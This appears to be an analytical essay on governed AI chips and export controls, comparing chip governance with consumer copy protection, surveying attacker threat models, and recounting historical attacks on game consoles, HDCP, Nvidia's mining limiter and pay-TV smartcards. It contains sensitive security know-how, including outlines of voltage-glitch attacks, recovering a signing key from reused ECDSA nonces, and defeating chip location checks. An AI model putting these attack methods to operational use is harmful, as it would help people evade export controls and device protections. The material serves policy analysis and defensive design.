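# State attackers and AI chip controls: what the record of hobbyist and pirate attacks leaves out

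## Governed AI chips and the comparison with consumer copy protection

A hardware-enabled mechanism is a function of an AI chip, or of its housing, that reports on or limits how the owner uses the chip. Chips with such a function are called governed, and those without one ungoverned. The idea has gained the most support in the United States, where the government has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 and has had trouble enforcing the restriction. The engineering is similar to that of digital rights management (DRM), the technology that keeps people from copying films or running pirated games, and people often judge governed chips by how well DRM has worked. Most attacks on DRM came from hobbyists and pirates, whereas a government trying to get round a governed chip would have its own laboratories, spies and perhaps chip factories.

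### The chips and their makers

An AI accelerator is a chip that does many multiplications and additions at once. These operations make up most of the computation in training and running a neural network. Most accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs), developed from the chips that draw video game graphics. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) report in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that training a leading model typically takes more than 100,000 H100s, which are data-centre GPUs from the American company Nvidia. They also cite an estimate that high-end AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, so a rule confined to these chips would barely affect the rest of the electronics industry.

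Nvidia designs its chips, but TSMC in Taiwan makes them, using lithography machines from the Dutch firm ASML to print the circuit patterns onto silicon. Other tools come from Japan and the United States. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacked beside the processor, comes mostly from South Korea, and without it the processor runs far below its potential. A country that wanted to make a leading accelerator alone would have to replace each of these suppliers, and a shortfall at any stage would hold back the rest. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), argues that because a few allied countries control the supply chain, only they would have to agree for every cutting-edge AI chip to carry a governance mechanism.

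Export controls already rest on the same concentration, but they work at the point of sale. Once a chip has left the country, the officials who licensed it have few ways of knowing where it goes. *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, calls the diversion of AI chips to China "indisputable", though nobody knows its volume.

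### Three mechanisms

An operating licence makes a chip's operation depend on permission that expires. The manufacturer or a regulator issues a licence key, signed cryptographically so that nobody else can forge it. The chip checks the signature before it starts work, and it stops or slows down if the licence expires without being renewed. CNAS compares this with the product keys that unlock commercial software. Because the licence expires, the regulator can disable a smuggled chip without finding it, simply by not renewing the licence. O'Gara and colleagues describe an offline version in which the chip itself enforces the licence and needs no constant connection to a server.

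Location verification lets a regulator estimate where a chip is. In the ping-based version that CSET favours, a server at a known place, a "landmark", sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with its secret key, and the server measures how long the exchange took. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond, so if the round trip took *t* milliseconds, the chip is at most 150 × *t* km away. (Light is a third slower in glass fibre, so the true limit is nearer 100 × *t*.) If an owner declares that a chip is in Singapore when it is really in Shanghai, some 3,800 km away, the chip cannot answer a server in Singapore in less than about 25 milliseconds. The owner can delay the reply but not speed it up, so relaying the message to Shanghai through a computer in Singapore does not help. An owner who extracted the secret key from the chip, however, could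 use a copy of it to reply from Singapore. According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), CSET puts the method's accuracy at about 20 miles at best, which is enough to distinguish Singapore from Shanghai but not from the Malaysian towns just across the strait. CSET would therefore add physical inspections to follow up the leads.

The other two parts depend on the security module, because an owner who could replace an accelerator's firmware, the low-level software that controls the hardware, could delete the licence check or falsify the location report. In CNAS's design, a hardened module on each chip checks that the firmware is genuine and up to date, and that there is a valid licence where the rules require one. If either check fails, the module blocks the chip from operating. The module can also support remote attestation,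 in which the chip sends a remote party a signed statement of what software it is running. Because the module requires current firmware, the manufacturer can also force a repair onto chips it sold years ago, provided their modules still work as designed.

CNAS points out that Apple, AMD, Intel and Nvidia already sell chips with many of the features that governed AI chips would need, and that Google uses on-chip checks to confirm that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres. In January 2024 it estimated that leading firms could close the remaining gaps in as little as 18 months, or up to four years, and that security against physical tampering would be the hard part. It also warned that companies do not typically design the commercial versions to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware.

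### What an attacker has to break

All three mechanisms depend on a root of trust, the part of a chip that holds its keys and checks its firmware. For example, when a phone starts, a small program permanently built into its processor at the factory checks the maker's signature on the next program before letting it run. That program checks the operating system, which checks the apps. Nothing checks the first program. Anyone who can alter it, or who holds the maker's signing key, can control the result of every later check.

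A successful attack is more useful to the attacker if it doesn't have to be repeated for each chip. Rohlf (2024), an essay by a security engineer, gives an example of each case. Suppose the firmware of every governed chip contains the same programming error, which lets an attacker run their own code. Whoever finds the error can switch off the governance mechanism on all the chips by sending each the same few bytes. This is a class break, in which one discovery defeats every device of the type with little further work. Suppose instead that each chip derives its own key from a physical unclonable function, a circuit whose output differs from chip to chip because of tiny accidents of manufacture. Extracting a key with special equipment is then a per-chip attack, because it unlocks only one chip and the attacker must do the work again for the next.

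If discovering an attack costs *F* and applying it to each chip costs *m*, then defeating *n* chips costs *F* + *n* × *m*. In a class break, *m* is close to zero, so the size of the fleet hardly affects the total. In a per-chip attack, *n* × *m* can be far larger than *F*. To take an invented example, if each extraction took one laboratory bench a full day, 100,000 chips would take about 270 bench-years, not counting the chips ruined along the way. No hobbyist could do that, but a government willing to equip 270 benches could do it in about a year. Even Rohlf's requirement, that the cost of an attack should at best rise in line with the number of chips, therefore doesn't establish whether a state could defeat the fleet without a figure for *m*.

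### Why DRM is the usual comparison

The designer of a DRM system has to guard against the customer, whereas in most computer security the owner of a device and its designer want the same thing. The holder of a bank card, for example, does not want a thief to clone it. A customer attacking DRM has the device at home, can take as long as they like, and can buy another if the first one breaks. In *Hacking the Sony Playstation 5*, commenting on a claimed theft of PlayStation 5 keys, the security writer Bruce Schneier recalled that he and Adam Shostack had written as early as 1999 about this problem of giving people devices with secrets inside them.

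A governed chip puts its designer in the same position. The possible attacker is the data-centre operator who bought the chip, perhaps from a smuggler, and wants to run it without a licence or away from its declared address. In April 2024, Rohlf responded to CNAS's report and a similar one from the research organisation RAND by describing the proposals as conceptually very similar to DRM in design, enforcement and implementation.

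CNAS and Rohlf considered much the same consumer technology but drew different conclusions. CNAS took the iPhone's controls on what software can run, and the security chips that stop cheating in online games, as evidence that the building blocks for governed chips exist. Rohlf accepted that the Secure Enclave, the part of an iPhone that guards its keys, has largely held up in recent years, but he did not think governed chips would necessarily do as well. Breaking into an iPhone to run unapproved software (a "jailbreak") does far less harm than getting round an export control, and he argued that anyone who wanted to defeat a governed chip would invest significantly more than any jailbreaker has. He expected such an attacker to buy chips in quantity to experiment on, and to extract the firmware and search it for flaws. He also expected attacks on the source code and the computers of the engineers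 who wrote it, which do not depend on how strong the chip is. He advised assuming that an adversary will find and use any flaw there is.

CNAS and Rohlf also disagree about patching. CNAS relies on the security module to force users to install patched firmware. Rohlf doubted that patching would be so straightforward with the hardware in an adversary's hands. Both can be right, because an expiring licence puts pressure on an owner only until they break the module.

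Rohlf argues from incentives and does not measure what states can do to a chip. Governing chips is also easier than enforcing DRM in some respects. Unlocking an AI chip yields only one usable chip, whereas a film stripped of its protection can be copied for free and shared worldwide. O'Gara and colleagues give hardware's physical nature as a main reason for governing it, in contrast to data and algorithms, which anyone can duplicate. Nobody inspects game consoles in people's homes, but CNAS thinks occasional visits to data centres are feasible in some settings, in which case it might be enough for a chip to show lasting traces of tampering. The consumer record could therefore make chip controls look either weaker or stronger than they are.

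### Where policy stands in December 2026

The main legislative proposal is the Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025. It covers chip location but not operating licences. MIT Technology Review, as summarised in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), reported in November that the draft would require some means of tracking advanced chips, such as facility inspections, company attestations or ping-based signals. Only ping-based signals require the chip itself to do anything, so the act could become law without producing many governed chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, objected in March 2026 that the tracking mandates were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and cosponsor of the act, told the magazine that Nvidia's representatives had said the opposite to him in private, though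 never in writing.

The act may pass as part of the annual defence bill, which Congress has enacted every year for more than half a century. By October 2026 the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of that bill (Cooper and Burke 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to the addition of the act and two other chip measures. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal 2026) describes his approval as the last one needed. The other two measures are the AI Overwatch Act, which would bar sales to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act, which would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment (Faisal 2026). As of 4 December the negotiators had not released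 the text, and none of the three measures was law.

On 30 November 2026, without a statute compelling it, Nvidia announced that it would require "neocloud" providers outside the United States, companies whose main business is renting out AI computing power, to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool for verifying the identity and location of its products for government audits. Voltgrid News noted that Nvidia gave no start date. The tool covers just over 100,000 GPUs, about as many as O'Gara and colleagues give for a single frontier training run. The technology was an optional software update when Reuters first reported on it, in a story The Standard carried as *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*. The update measured time delays and used the GPU's confidential computing features, which shield data and code from the rest of the machine. The new requirement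 makes the software mandatory for these providers, but does not by itself harden the chip against an owner determined to defeat the verification.

Licensing is further off. Foster once outlined to Reuters a single bill that would have tracked chips and prevented unlicensed ones from starting up. He now says he will introduce separate legislation in the new year to require licences for operating advanced GPUs. An attack would then matter much more, because a working licence system could turn a chip off, while a false location report only hides it.

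### Two ways round a governed chip

A state that cannot break the controls on AI chips can try to manufacture its own, an option that console pirates did not seriously have. In 2024 Rohlf pointed to China's plans for new semiconductor projects as a sign of how much it would spend. He argued that there is no protection at all unless every sufficiently powerful GPU carries a mechanism, because an adversary will take the shortest path to the computing power it needs. This seems too strong. If an adversary can get only a small number of slow chips without the mechanism, controlling the rest still gives some protection, and how much depends on how many chips it can make and how fast they are.

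Whether the record of attacks on consumer copy protection understates the threat from states depends on two questions, which call for different evidence. The first is whether a state can defeat a governed chip, either by attacking the hardware or by stealing the keys and other secrets that protect it. The second is whether a state can make or buy enough ungoverned chips that it doesn't need to defeat governed ones.

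## How threat models separate amateurs, criminals and states

A threat model describes who might attack a system and what capabilities they might have. Designers need one before they choose defences, because keeping out a student with a soldering iron costs much less than keeping out an intelligence service. Security engineers have ranked attackers by capability since at least 1991, and AI governance researchers have recently added their own rankings. The rankings that mention states put them at or near the top, but differ on what states have that other attackers lack.

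### IBM's three classes

In 1991 Abraham, Dolan, Double and Stevens described the design of IBM's secure hardware and divided its possible attackers into three classes. Clever outsiders (Class I) are often very intelligent but may not know the system well. They have moderately sophisticated equipment and usually look for an existing weakness. Knowledgeable insiders (Class II) have specialist training, potential access to most of the system and often very good instruments. Funded organisations (Class III) can put together teams of specialists, use the most advanced analysis tools and design new attacks. They may also recruit insiders.

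The classes don't mention states. An intelligence service counts as a funded organisation, but so does a large criminal business or a rival chipmaker. Recruiting insiders matters a good deal for governed chips, because an employee who can sign firmware may be more useful to an attacker than any microscope.

Anderson and Kuhn (1996), in *Tamper Resistance*, revisited the classes five years later and gave reasons to doubt the boundaries between them, since attackers could use expensive tools they did not own. By then the world had several hundred professionally equipped semiconductor laboratories, some in universities, and clever outsiders had sometimes gained access to them through student projects. A focused ion beam, a tool that cuts and rewires circuits on a finished chip, cost several million dollars, but an attacker on a low budget could rent time on one.

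Anderson and Kuhn thought the critical question was whether the attacker could get unsupervised access to the device. Banks used a security module that a service engineer could have defeated over two visits, by disabling the tamper protection on the first and taking the keys on the second. The banks accepted this risk because they kept the modules under observation and controlled the visits. Owners of governed chips have unsupervised access, as console owners do, so a state has no advantage over a hobbyist in this respect.

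### Points for a smartcard attack

Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating secure products, uses points instead of classes. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, publishes the current European table for smartcards in *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025). An evaluator works out how someone could defeat the card and gives points for the time, expertise, knowledge of the design, number of sample cards and equipment that the attack needs. The evaluator also gives points for special test samples, but neither example below uses them.

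The evaluator scores each factor twice, once for "identification" (finding the attack and showing that it succeeds) and once for "exploitation" (repeating it on another card by following written instructions). These correspond roughly to the fixed cost *F* and the cost per chip *m* in the previous section. If the attack scores 16 to 20 points in total, the card counts as resistant only to attackers with "basic" potential. If it scores 31 or more, the card counts as resistant to attackers with "high" potential, the top rating.

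Two hypothetical attacks on a governed chip show how the points add up. In the first, a hobbyist spends two months looking for a voltage glitch, a brief disturbance of the power supply that makes the chip accept firmware it should reject. The hobbyist uses public documents, a few chips and a glitching kit, which ENISA classes as standard equipment (up to €10,000). In the second, a state's team works for three months from stolen design files that only a small group at the manufacturer was allowed to see. The team uses a high-end focused ion beam and a high-end electron microscope, both of which ENISA classes as bespoke (over €200,000). It uses up 50 chips and finds a circuit edit that disables the licence check. Repeating the edit on each further chip takes one expert several days with the ion beam.

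| Factor | Hobbyist, finding the attack | Hobbyist, repeating it | State, finding the attack | State, repeating it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 5 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Expertise | 5 | 2 | 7 | 4 |
| Knowledge of the design | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Samples | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Equipment | 1 | 2 | 7 | 6 |
| Subtotal | 11 | 7 | 27 | 14 |

The hobbyist's attack scores 18 and the state's scores 41. Equipment accounts for 10 points of the 23-point difference and stolen knowledge for 6. Time accounts for only 1, because the hobbyist also spent a long time on the attack.

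If the 41-point attack were the easiest way to defeat a chip, the chip would earn the top rating, even though the state in the example succeeds. The rating means that an attack is difficult, and the top band has no upper limit. Evaluators also test for less time than a state might. ENISA expects testing a new chip to take about three person-months.

The points do take account of class breaks. If the state's laboratory work had revealed a master key common to all the chips, ENISA's rules would give no points for exploitation, because the written instructions would include the key. The total would fall from 41 to 27, which is only "moderate", and the chip would miss the top rating. The table is less useful for a per-chip attack, because its 14 points for exploitation describe the work on one more chip and stay at 14 whether the state wants to unlock ten chips or 100,000.

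### RAND's five levels

In a study of how to protect AI models from theft, RAND (2024) sorted operations into five levels of "operational capacity". Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report on protecting the methods behind the models, use the same levels:

- Level 1 is one person with some professional expertise, several days and up to $1,000. Many hobbyist hackers belong here.
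- Level 2 is one capable professional with several weeks and up to $10,000.
- Level 3 is ten experienced professionals with several months and up to $1 million, such as a well-known criminal group. It also includes a firm's own employees acting against it.
- Level 4 is 100 people with a year and up to $10 million. The leading cyber powers can each run more than 100 such operations a year.
- Level 5 is 1,000 people with several years and up to $1 billion. Only the most capable states do this, and only for a handful of top priorities.

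Besides more money and staff, operations at levels 4 and 5 have legal cover and can intercept communications networks. Level 5 operations also have access that the state has built up over decades, and expertise years ahead of anything public. RAND consulted experts on 38 methods of attack and concluded that eight were probably infeasible for levels 1 to 3 but feasible for level 4 or 5. The experts agreed much less about levels 4 and 5 than about the lower levels.

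RAND gives two reasons why outsiders tend to underestimate states. First, states reuse their tools, so an attack costs them far less than developing the capability from scratch. In the example above, ENISA's table gives a state 13 points for bespoke instruments, although it may have owned them for years. Second, state attacks often stay secret. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Hobbyists often publish what they find, so any record compiled from public attacks will underrepresent states.

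RAND designed the levels for a different situation, in which a foreign state tries to steal something secretly from a company that guards it. It warns that a company would find it much harder to defend itself against its own country's intelligence services. A governed chip in a Chinese data centre would be in that position from the start, because the Chinese state wouldn't need to break in. The levels fit better for sabotage of the supply chain and for theft of the keys that sign firmware and licences, which stay with the manufacturer or the regulator. Experts in Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' study thought hardware supply-chain attacks much harder for attackers at levels 1 and 2, because these attacks need physical access, relationships with manufacturers or a long-term presence.

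### Attackers of AI chips

CNAS distinguishes three settings for governed chips: minimally, covertly and openly adversarial. The settings describe how the chips' owner behaves, regardless of budget. CNAS uses "adversary" to mean anyone trying to get round the mechanism, including a company that only wants to evade a regulation. The setting determines the defence, because traces of tampering are useful only where inspectors can look for them. Elsewhere, the chip has to withstand the attack.

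Petrie and Aarne (2025) develop this distinction further in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. Their proposal, flexHEG, would add a processor that checks how the accelerator is used and an enclosure that protects against tampering. A covert attacker breaks the rules only if it expects to escape detection, whereas an overt attacker doesn't mind being detected.

Secrecy limits how many people can take part in an attack. Petrie and Aarne expect a company evading domestic rules to use only a few trusted employees, since others might report it, though they note that dozens of people worked on Volkswagen's emissions cheating. A state secretly violating a treaty might employ hundreds of specialists. A state that openly abandoned the treaty might assign thousands of experts to finding flaws, then set up a process for disabling the mechanism on one chip after another. These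 estimates are Petrie and Aarne's judgements and do not come from observed cases.

Secrecy also limits how many chips an attacker can tamper with. If inspections are random, a company can visibly tamper with only as many chips as it could plausibly report lost. A state that tampers openly has no such limit, and a tamper-evident enclosure won't stop it because the enclosure only shows traces of tampering. Petrie and Aarne therefore want a tamper-responsive enclosure against overt attackers, which would permanently disable the accelerator before an attacker could extract its keys or bypass its checks.

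Under export controls, the same attacker can be overt in how it treats the hardware and covert over the network. A Chinese company running smuggled chips doesn't expect an American inspector, so it can damage the housing as much as it likes. If it is faking a location report, though, the signals it sends still have to look genuine. Once it has disabled an operating licence, it has little left to fake. Tamper evidence would therefore help much less against smuggling than in a treaty with inspections.

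Under a treaty, the states being inspected may help design and manufacture the mechanism, a danger that game console makers did not face from pirates. Petrie and Aarne suggest that one of these states could steer the design towards an enclosure that a particular type of laser attack can defeat.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes spreading thousands of small licence-checking circuits across each chip. The main attacker in its threat model is a secret non-government project with about $1 billion and considerable hardware expertise that wants to unlock chips at scale without being noticed. The security goal is to prevent unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more. A budget of $1 billion allows $100,000 per chip for 10,000 chips but only $1,000 per chip for a million, so the attacker could afford a laborious method for the smaller number but not the larger.

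A state that attacks openly is Petrie's "ambitious" case. Petrie's private project already has as much money as RAND's level 5, so the state must differ in something other than money. It may have helped design or manufacture the chips, it may know of secret weaknesses in the cryptography, and it may already have the tools and trained people. A rich criminal would find most of these hard to buy.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) divides attackers into three tiers. Commercial actors mostly look for flaws in firmware and licence checks, or disguise what they are computing. Well-resourced non-state groups, working in countries that tolerate them, can also use some physical attacks, such as measuring a chip's power consumption to work out its keys. States have semiconductor failure-analysis laboratories, where they can edit circuits or reverse-engineer the whole chip. Ansari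 doubts that a state could do this chip by chip to a large fleet, and sees a greater danger that a state might insert a backdoor during design, packaging or manufacture that would be in every chip of a production run.

Some of these boundaries look wrong. Ansari places voltage glitching in the middle tier, although ENISA lists a glitching workstation among tools that cost no more than €10,000, which a small company or a serious hobbyist could afford. Ansari's standard for states is also too weak for export controls. Ansari wants attacks by well-resourced groups to cost more than compliance, but asks only that a state's attack leave evidence, as under International Atomic Energy Agency inspections. This could deter a state that has signed a treaty and wants to appear to comply, but it would not deter one that never agreed to the controls and admits no inspectors.

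| Scheme | What it sorts by | Most demanding case | What a state adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM's classes, as given by Anderson and Kuhn | Skill, access and tools | A funded organisation | Not stated |
| Common Criteria points, from ENISA | Difficulty of the attack | 31 points or more | Not stated, but secret knowledge and costly tools score highly |
| Operational capacity, from RAND | People, time, money and existing access | 1,000 people, years and up to $1 billion | Legal cover, interception, decades of preparation |
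| CNAS | How openly the owner resists | Openly adversarial | Not stated |
| Petrie and Aarne | Purpose of the controls, and secrecy | An overt state with thousands of experts | Scale, and a possible part in the design |
| Petrie | Type of actor, and secrecy | An overt state with physical access | Secret cryptographic knowledge, existing tools, a possible part in manufacture |
| Ansari | Type of actor | A state with specialised laboratories | Circuit editing and supply-chain backdoors |

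### Motive and likelihood

Most of these schemes rank attackers by what they could do and include little about whether anyone would want to attack or how many people would try. The covert and overt categories are a partial exception because they describe what an attacker is willing to risk. RAND's feasibility ratings also allow for an attacker who is deterred by the cost or the danger, but they assume that the attacker wants the model.

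The number of attempts can matter more than the attacker's capability. RAND points out that its ratings apply to a single operation, and that somebody is more likely to succeed if many people try. If 200 hobbyists attack a device independently, each with a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. A single state operation with a 50% chance would be less likely to break the device. If the successful hobbyist publishes a class break, states can use it without having to find it themselves. However, far fewer people can experiment on a data-centre accelerator than on a games console, so governed chips would probably attract fewer hobbyist attempts.

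If even the most capable states can mount only a handful of level 5 operations, governed chips have to compete with military and diplomatic targets for those states' best people. Rohlf argues plausibly that defeating an export control is worth more effort than jailbreaking a phone, but neither that argument nor any of the threat models estimates how likely a state is to make defeating chip controls a top priority.

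Petrie and Aarne say that a mechanism is secure enough if getting round it costs more than it is worth to most actors in most circumstances. This is a sensible test, but it needs a figure for the benefit, which they don't supply. For a state that already holds *n* governed chips, an attack is worthwhile if

*F* + *n* × *m* + *p* × *L* < *n* × *v*

where *p* is the chance of detection, *L* is what detection would cost the state, and *v* is the value of getting one chip to work without restrictions. Rankings by means are about *F* and *m*. The distinction between covert and overt attackers is about *p* × *L*, which an overt attacker is prepared to pay. The schemes say almost nothing about *v*.

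The value of *v* can't exceed the cost of getting the same computing power from ungoverned chips. If a state can make those for less than the attack would cost per chip, it has no reason to attack, however good its laboratories are. None of the seven schemes ranks such a state as an attacker. Ansari comes closest, warning elsewhere in the paper that export controls will lose their leverage if advanced chipmaking spreads beyond a few companies, but the paper's tier for states covers only attacks on governed chips and their supply chain. A threat model written for chip designers can reasonably omit this state, because designers can't prevent another country from building a factory, but a government deciding whether to require governed chips has to consider it.

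## Who broke consumer devices, and with what means

The threat models for AI chips rest largely on expert judgement, but makers of consumer devices have faced real attackers for decades. In most of the best-known cases, which involve game consoles, a hobbyist or small group succeeded with cheap equipment. The attackers of pay television, by contrast, included experienced pirates, at least one of whom went to work for a company with its own laboratory. That company resembled a state attacker more closely than any console hacker did.

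### Game consoles

Console makers often sell the machine for less than it costs to build and profit from games, as the firmware company 3mdeb explains in *Platform Security Summit 2019 impressions. Part 1* (2019). They therefore restrict the console to software they have signed. Some owners want to play copied games, while others want to run Linux or their own programs, known as homebrew.

The root of trust in the first Xbox, which Microsoft released in 2001, was a hidden 512-byte program in one of the support chips, stored with a key for decrypting the next stage of start-up. Andrew Huang was then a graduate student at MIT, and he told the podcast Darknet Diaries that he had taken apart every game console he had owned since childhood. *Keeping Secrets in Hardware* (Huang 2002) describes the ways he considered of reading the program. He rejected opening the chip as too difficult and expensive,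 because it would have required a laboratory to strip the chip's layers and an electron microscope. A commercial analyser for the connection between the chip and the rest of the console cost more than $25,000. But the connection had only ten signals, and the program crossed it unencrypted whenever the console started. Huang built a circuit board for about $50, soldered it on and recorded the traffic with a programmable chip from his thesis project. The work took three weeks of his spare time. Every Xbox contained the same secret, so extracting it from one console revealed it for all of them, which is known as a class break.

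Huang added in a postscript that another hacker, known as visor, had found an attack that took less work. The console ran start-up commands from an unprotected memory chip before it checked anything, so an attacker could change those commands and bypass the security without knowing the key.

The security of Sony's PlayStation 3 held for about four years. In January 2010, George Hotz used electrical interference on the console's memory connection to gain control of the hypervisor, the program that supervises all the others, but the method was unreliable. In August, a company announced a USB device that let owners run copied games. In December, the hobbyist group fail0verflow presented *Console Hacking 2010, PS3 Epic Fail* (2010) at the Chaos Communication Congress, describing an error in Sony's digital signatures.

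To sign a program, Sony's method combines a private key *d*, a number *z* that depends on the program, and a random number *k* that must be different every time. The signature consists of two numbers. One is *r*, which depends only on *k*, and the other is

*s* = (*z* + *r* × *d*) / *k*

where the arithmetic is modulo a large fixed number. Sony did not randomise *k*, as SiliconANGLE (2011) reported. With the same *k* in two signatures, subtracting one equation from the other removes *d* and gives *k* = (*z*₁ − *z*₂) / (*s*₁ − *s*₂). Putting *k* back into either equation then gives *d*. A commenter on Slashdot (2010) pointed out that two signatures were enough and that the calculation took hardly any computing power. Anyone with *d* could sign software that the consoles would accept as Sony's.

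The Nintendo Switch had a programming error in its boot ROM, the permanent program that starts the chain of checks. In April 2018 Katherine Temkin and the hacking group ReSwitched published a way to exploit it through the Nvidia processor's recovery mode, which accepted data over USB. An attacker could send more data than the program had reserved space for, so that the excess overwrote other memory and the processor ran the attacker's code. According to commenters on Hacker News, an owner could enter the recovery mode by connecting two pins in the controller connector. Nintendo could correct the error only in new consoles. Team Xecuter, a group that sold modification kits, used the flaw in a product for people who wanted to play copied games. For the corrected consoles, it developed kits that glitched the processor's power supply instead. US prosecutors charged three alleged leaders of the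 group in 2020, and one of them, Gary Bowser, was sentenced to 40 months in prison in 2022.

When Microsoft designed the Xbox One, which went on sale in 2013, it assumed that the owner could tamper with everything outside the main processor, including the memory and hard disk. According to 3mdeb's report of a talk by Microsoft's Tony Chen, the company wanted an attack to cost more than the price of ten games, or about $600. It did not try to stop people with the tools that chipmakers use for analysis. In *Guarding Against Physical Attacks*, Chen (2019) said that hackers had modified every earlier console to enable piracy but had failed to do so with the Xbox One for nearly six years.

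In 2026 the security researcher Markus Gaasedelen demonstrated an attack on the Xbox One's boot ROM. He chose it because Microsoft could replace the rest of the software and its keys after a break, but not the boot ROM, according to the abstract of the talk, RE//verse's *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026). Gaasedelen could not observe the chip's internal workings directly and had to develop new tools, according to a report quoted in Schneier's *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked* (2026). The attack uses two voltage glitches during start-up. The first makes the processor skip the code that switches on memory protection, and the second diverts it to the attacker's data. Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One*, an article that promotes testing against such attacks, puts the chance of success at about 1% for each glitch, or 1 in 10,000 for both. Finding the right timing took millions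 of attempts.

Microsoft can't patch the flaw, which affects early models of the console. Even so, it is only partly a class break. Others can reuse Gaasedelen's method, but they have to open and wire up each console, then restart it about 10,000 times on average. If each restart took one second, that would take nearly three hours.

A Hacker News commenter says that people copied games from the Xbox One before 2026 using an exploit called Collateral Damage, so the claim that nobody had broken the console by then needs some qualification. TechSpot more cautiously calls Gaasedelen's attack the first public, reproducible breach of the console's hardware-level defences.

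### The HDCP master key and Nvidia's mining limiter

HDCP is a system from Intel that encrypts video on its way from a player to a screen. Each device has 40 secret numbers and a public identifier, a list of 40 ones and zeros. To agree on a key, each device adds up the secret numbers whose positions are marked with a one in the other device's identifier. The two totals match because all the secret numbers come from one master table *M* with 40 rows and 40 columns, symmetric about its diagonal. The device with identifier *a* computes *b* · (*Ma*), and the device with identifier *b* computes *a* · (*Mb*), which is equal.

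HDCP, Intel's copy protection for digital video connections, calculates each device's secret numbers from a master table. Because those numbers are a linear function of the device's identifier, the numbers from about 40 devices are enough to work out the whole table, as academic cryptographers showed in 2001. In September 2010 someone anonymously posted the table online, and Intel confirmed that it was genuine. Blacklisting pirate devices was then of little use, because anyone could calculate valid numbers for a new one. Nobody has publicly established whether the person who posted the table worked it out from enough devices' numbers or got a copy from an insider.

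Nvidia's mining limiter is the closest consumer precedent for a governed AI chip, because it restricted what the owner of a GPU could compute. In February 2021 Nvidia began selling a graphics card, the RTX 3060, that detected mining of the cryptocurrency Ethereum and ran it at about half speed. The restriction relied on checks between the card's driver, firmware and silicon. Within weeks Nvidia accidentally released a test driver without the limit. Nvidia put a revised limiter into later cards, but in August a mining program let them mine at about 70% of full speed.

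In February 2022 Lapsus$, a loose extortion group that included teenagers, broke into Nvidia's network, stole internal files and demanded that the company remove the limiter. The files it leaked included two of Nvidia's certificates for signing software, which criminals then used to sign malware. In May the mining company NiceHash released software that restored full speed on most cards. It is not publicly known whether the stolen files helped NiceHash. None of these people is reported to have opened a chip.

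### Pay television

A pay-television company broadcasts the same scrambled signal to everyone, and a smartcard in each subscriber's set-top box holds the keys to unscramble it. Someone who extracts the code and keys from one card can make counterfeits. The incentive to do this was large. Zetter (2008), in *From the Eye of a Legal Storm, Murdoch's Satellite-TV Hacker Tells All*, reported that DirecTV and Dish Network, the two main American satellite broadcasters, together took in $7.4 billion in one quarter of 2008.

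Broadcasters sent signals that disabled pirate cards, and pirates repaired the cards. Christopher Tarnovsky repaired cards while working as a software engineer for a semiconductor company in Massachusetts. According to the Wired passage quoted in Slashdot's *Satellite TV Hacker Tells His Story*, he accepted an offer of $20,000 to fix disabled cards, then analysed each new countermeasure and found a way round it. By 2008 he had a laboratory with thousands of dollars' worth of microscopes and computers for studying chips.

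In between, Tarnovsky worked for NDS, which made DirecTV's cards and belonged mostly to Rupert Murdoch's News Corporation. NDS had suffered badly from piracy in the late 1990s and hired him to combat it. *Murdoch Firm Accused of Sabotage, Hackers, TV pirates*, a press report on an ecoustics forum, mentions an affidavit in which Oliver Kömmerling, known for a guide to breaking smartcards, acknowledged helping NDS set up a research laboratory in Haifa, Israel. Two competitors accused NDS of breaking their cards there and giving the results to pirates.

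The French broadcaster Canal+ sued NDS for $1 billion in March 2002. The complaint alleged that NDS's Israeli laboratory had examined Canal+'s card electrically and optically with "expensive machinery", and that NDS had extracted the code in 1998 and sent it to California with instructions to publish it (*News Corp accused of secretly breaking TV copy-protection scheme*, a news story circulated by McCullagh, 2002). A Canadian hacker, Allen Menard, posted the disputed file on his website in March 1999 (*Breaking the pay-TV code-breakers*, Australian Financial Review, 2002). The complaint blamed the leak for a spread of counterfeit cards in pubs, clubs and markets, and the British broadcaster ITV Digital claimed to have lost £100 million (*NDS calls $1 billion TV smart card cracking lawsuit baseless*, Pinsent Masons). NDS denied the allegations. Canal+ dropped the suit before a verdict, after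 News Corporation and Telecom Italia bought the satellite platform Telepiù from its parent company (*Canal Plus Drops NDS Suit*, Next TV).

EchoStar, the company behind Dish Network, sued NDS in 2003, and the case went to trial. According to *Echostar Satellite, et al v. NDS Group PLC, et al* (U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, 2008), two NDS employees had reverse-engineered an EchoStar card and written a report on its vulnerabilities. In December 2000, an unknown person posted online a method for reverse-engineering the card. EchoStar spent $94.6 million replacing the cards and blamed NDS. At trial, NDS's engineers in Haifa did not dispute the reverse engineering but denied leaking anything, and NDS argued that information about hacking EchoStar had been online since 1996 (Next TV's *EchoStar Wins Piracy Case*).

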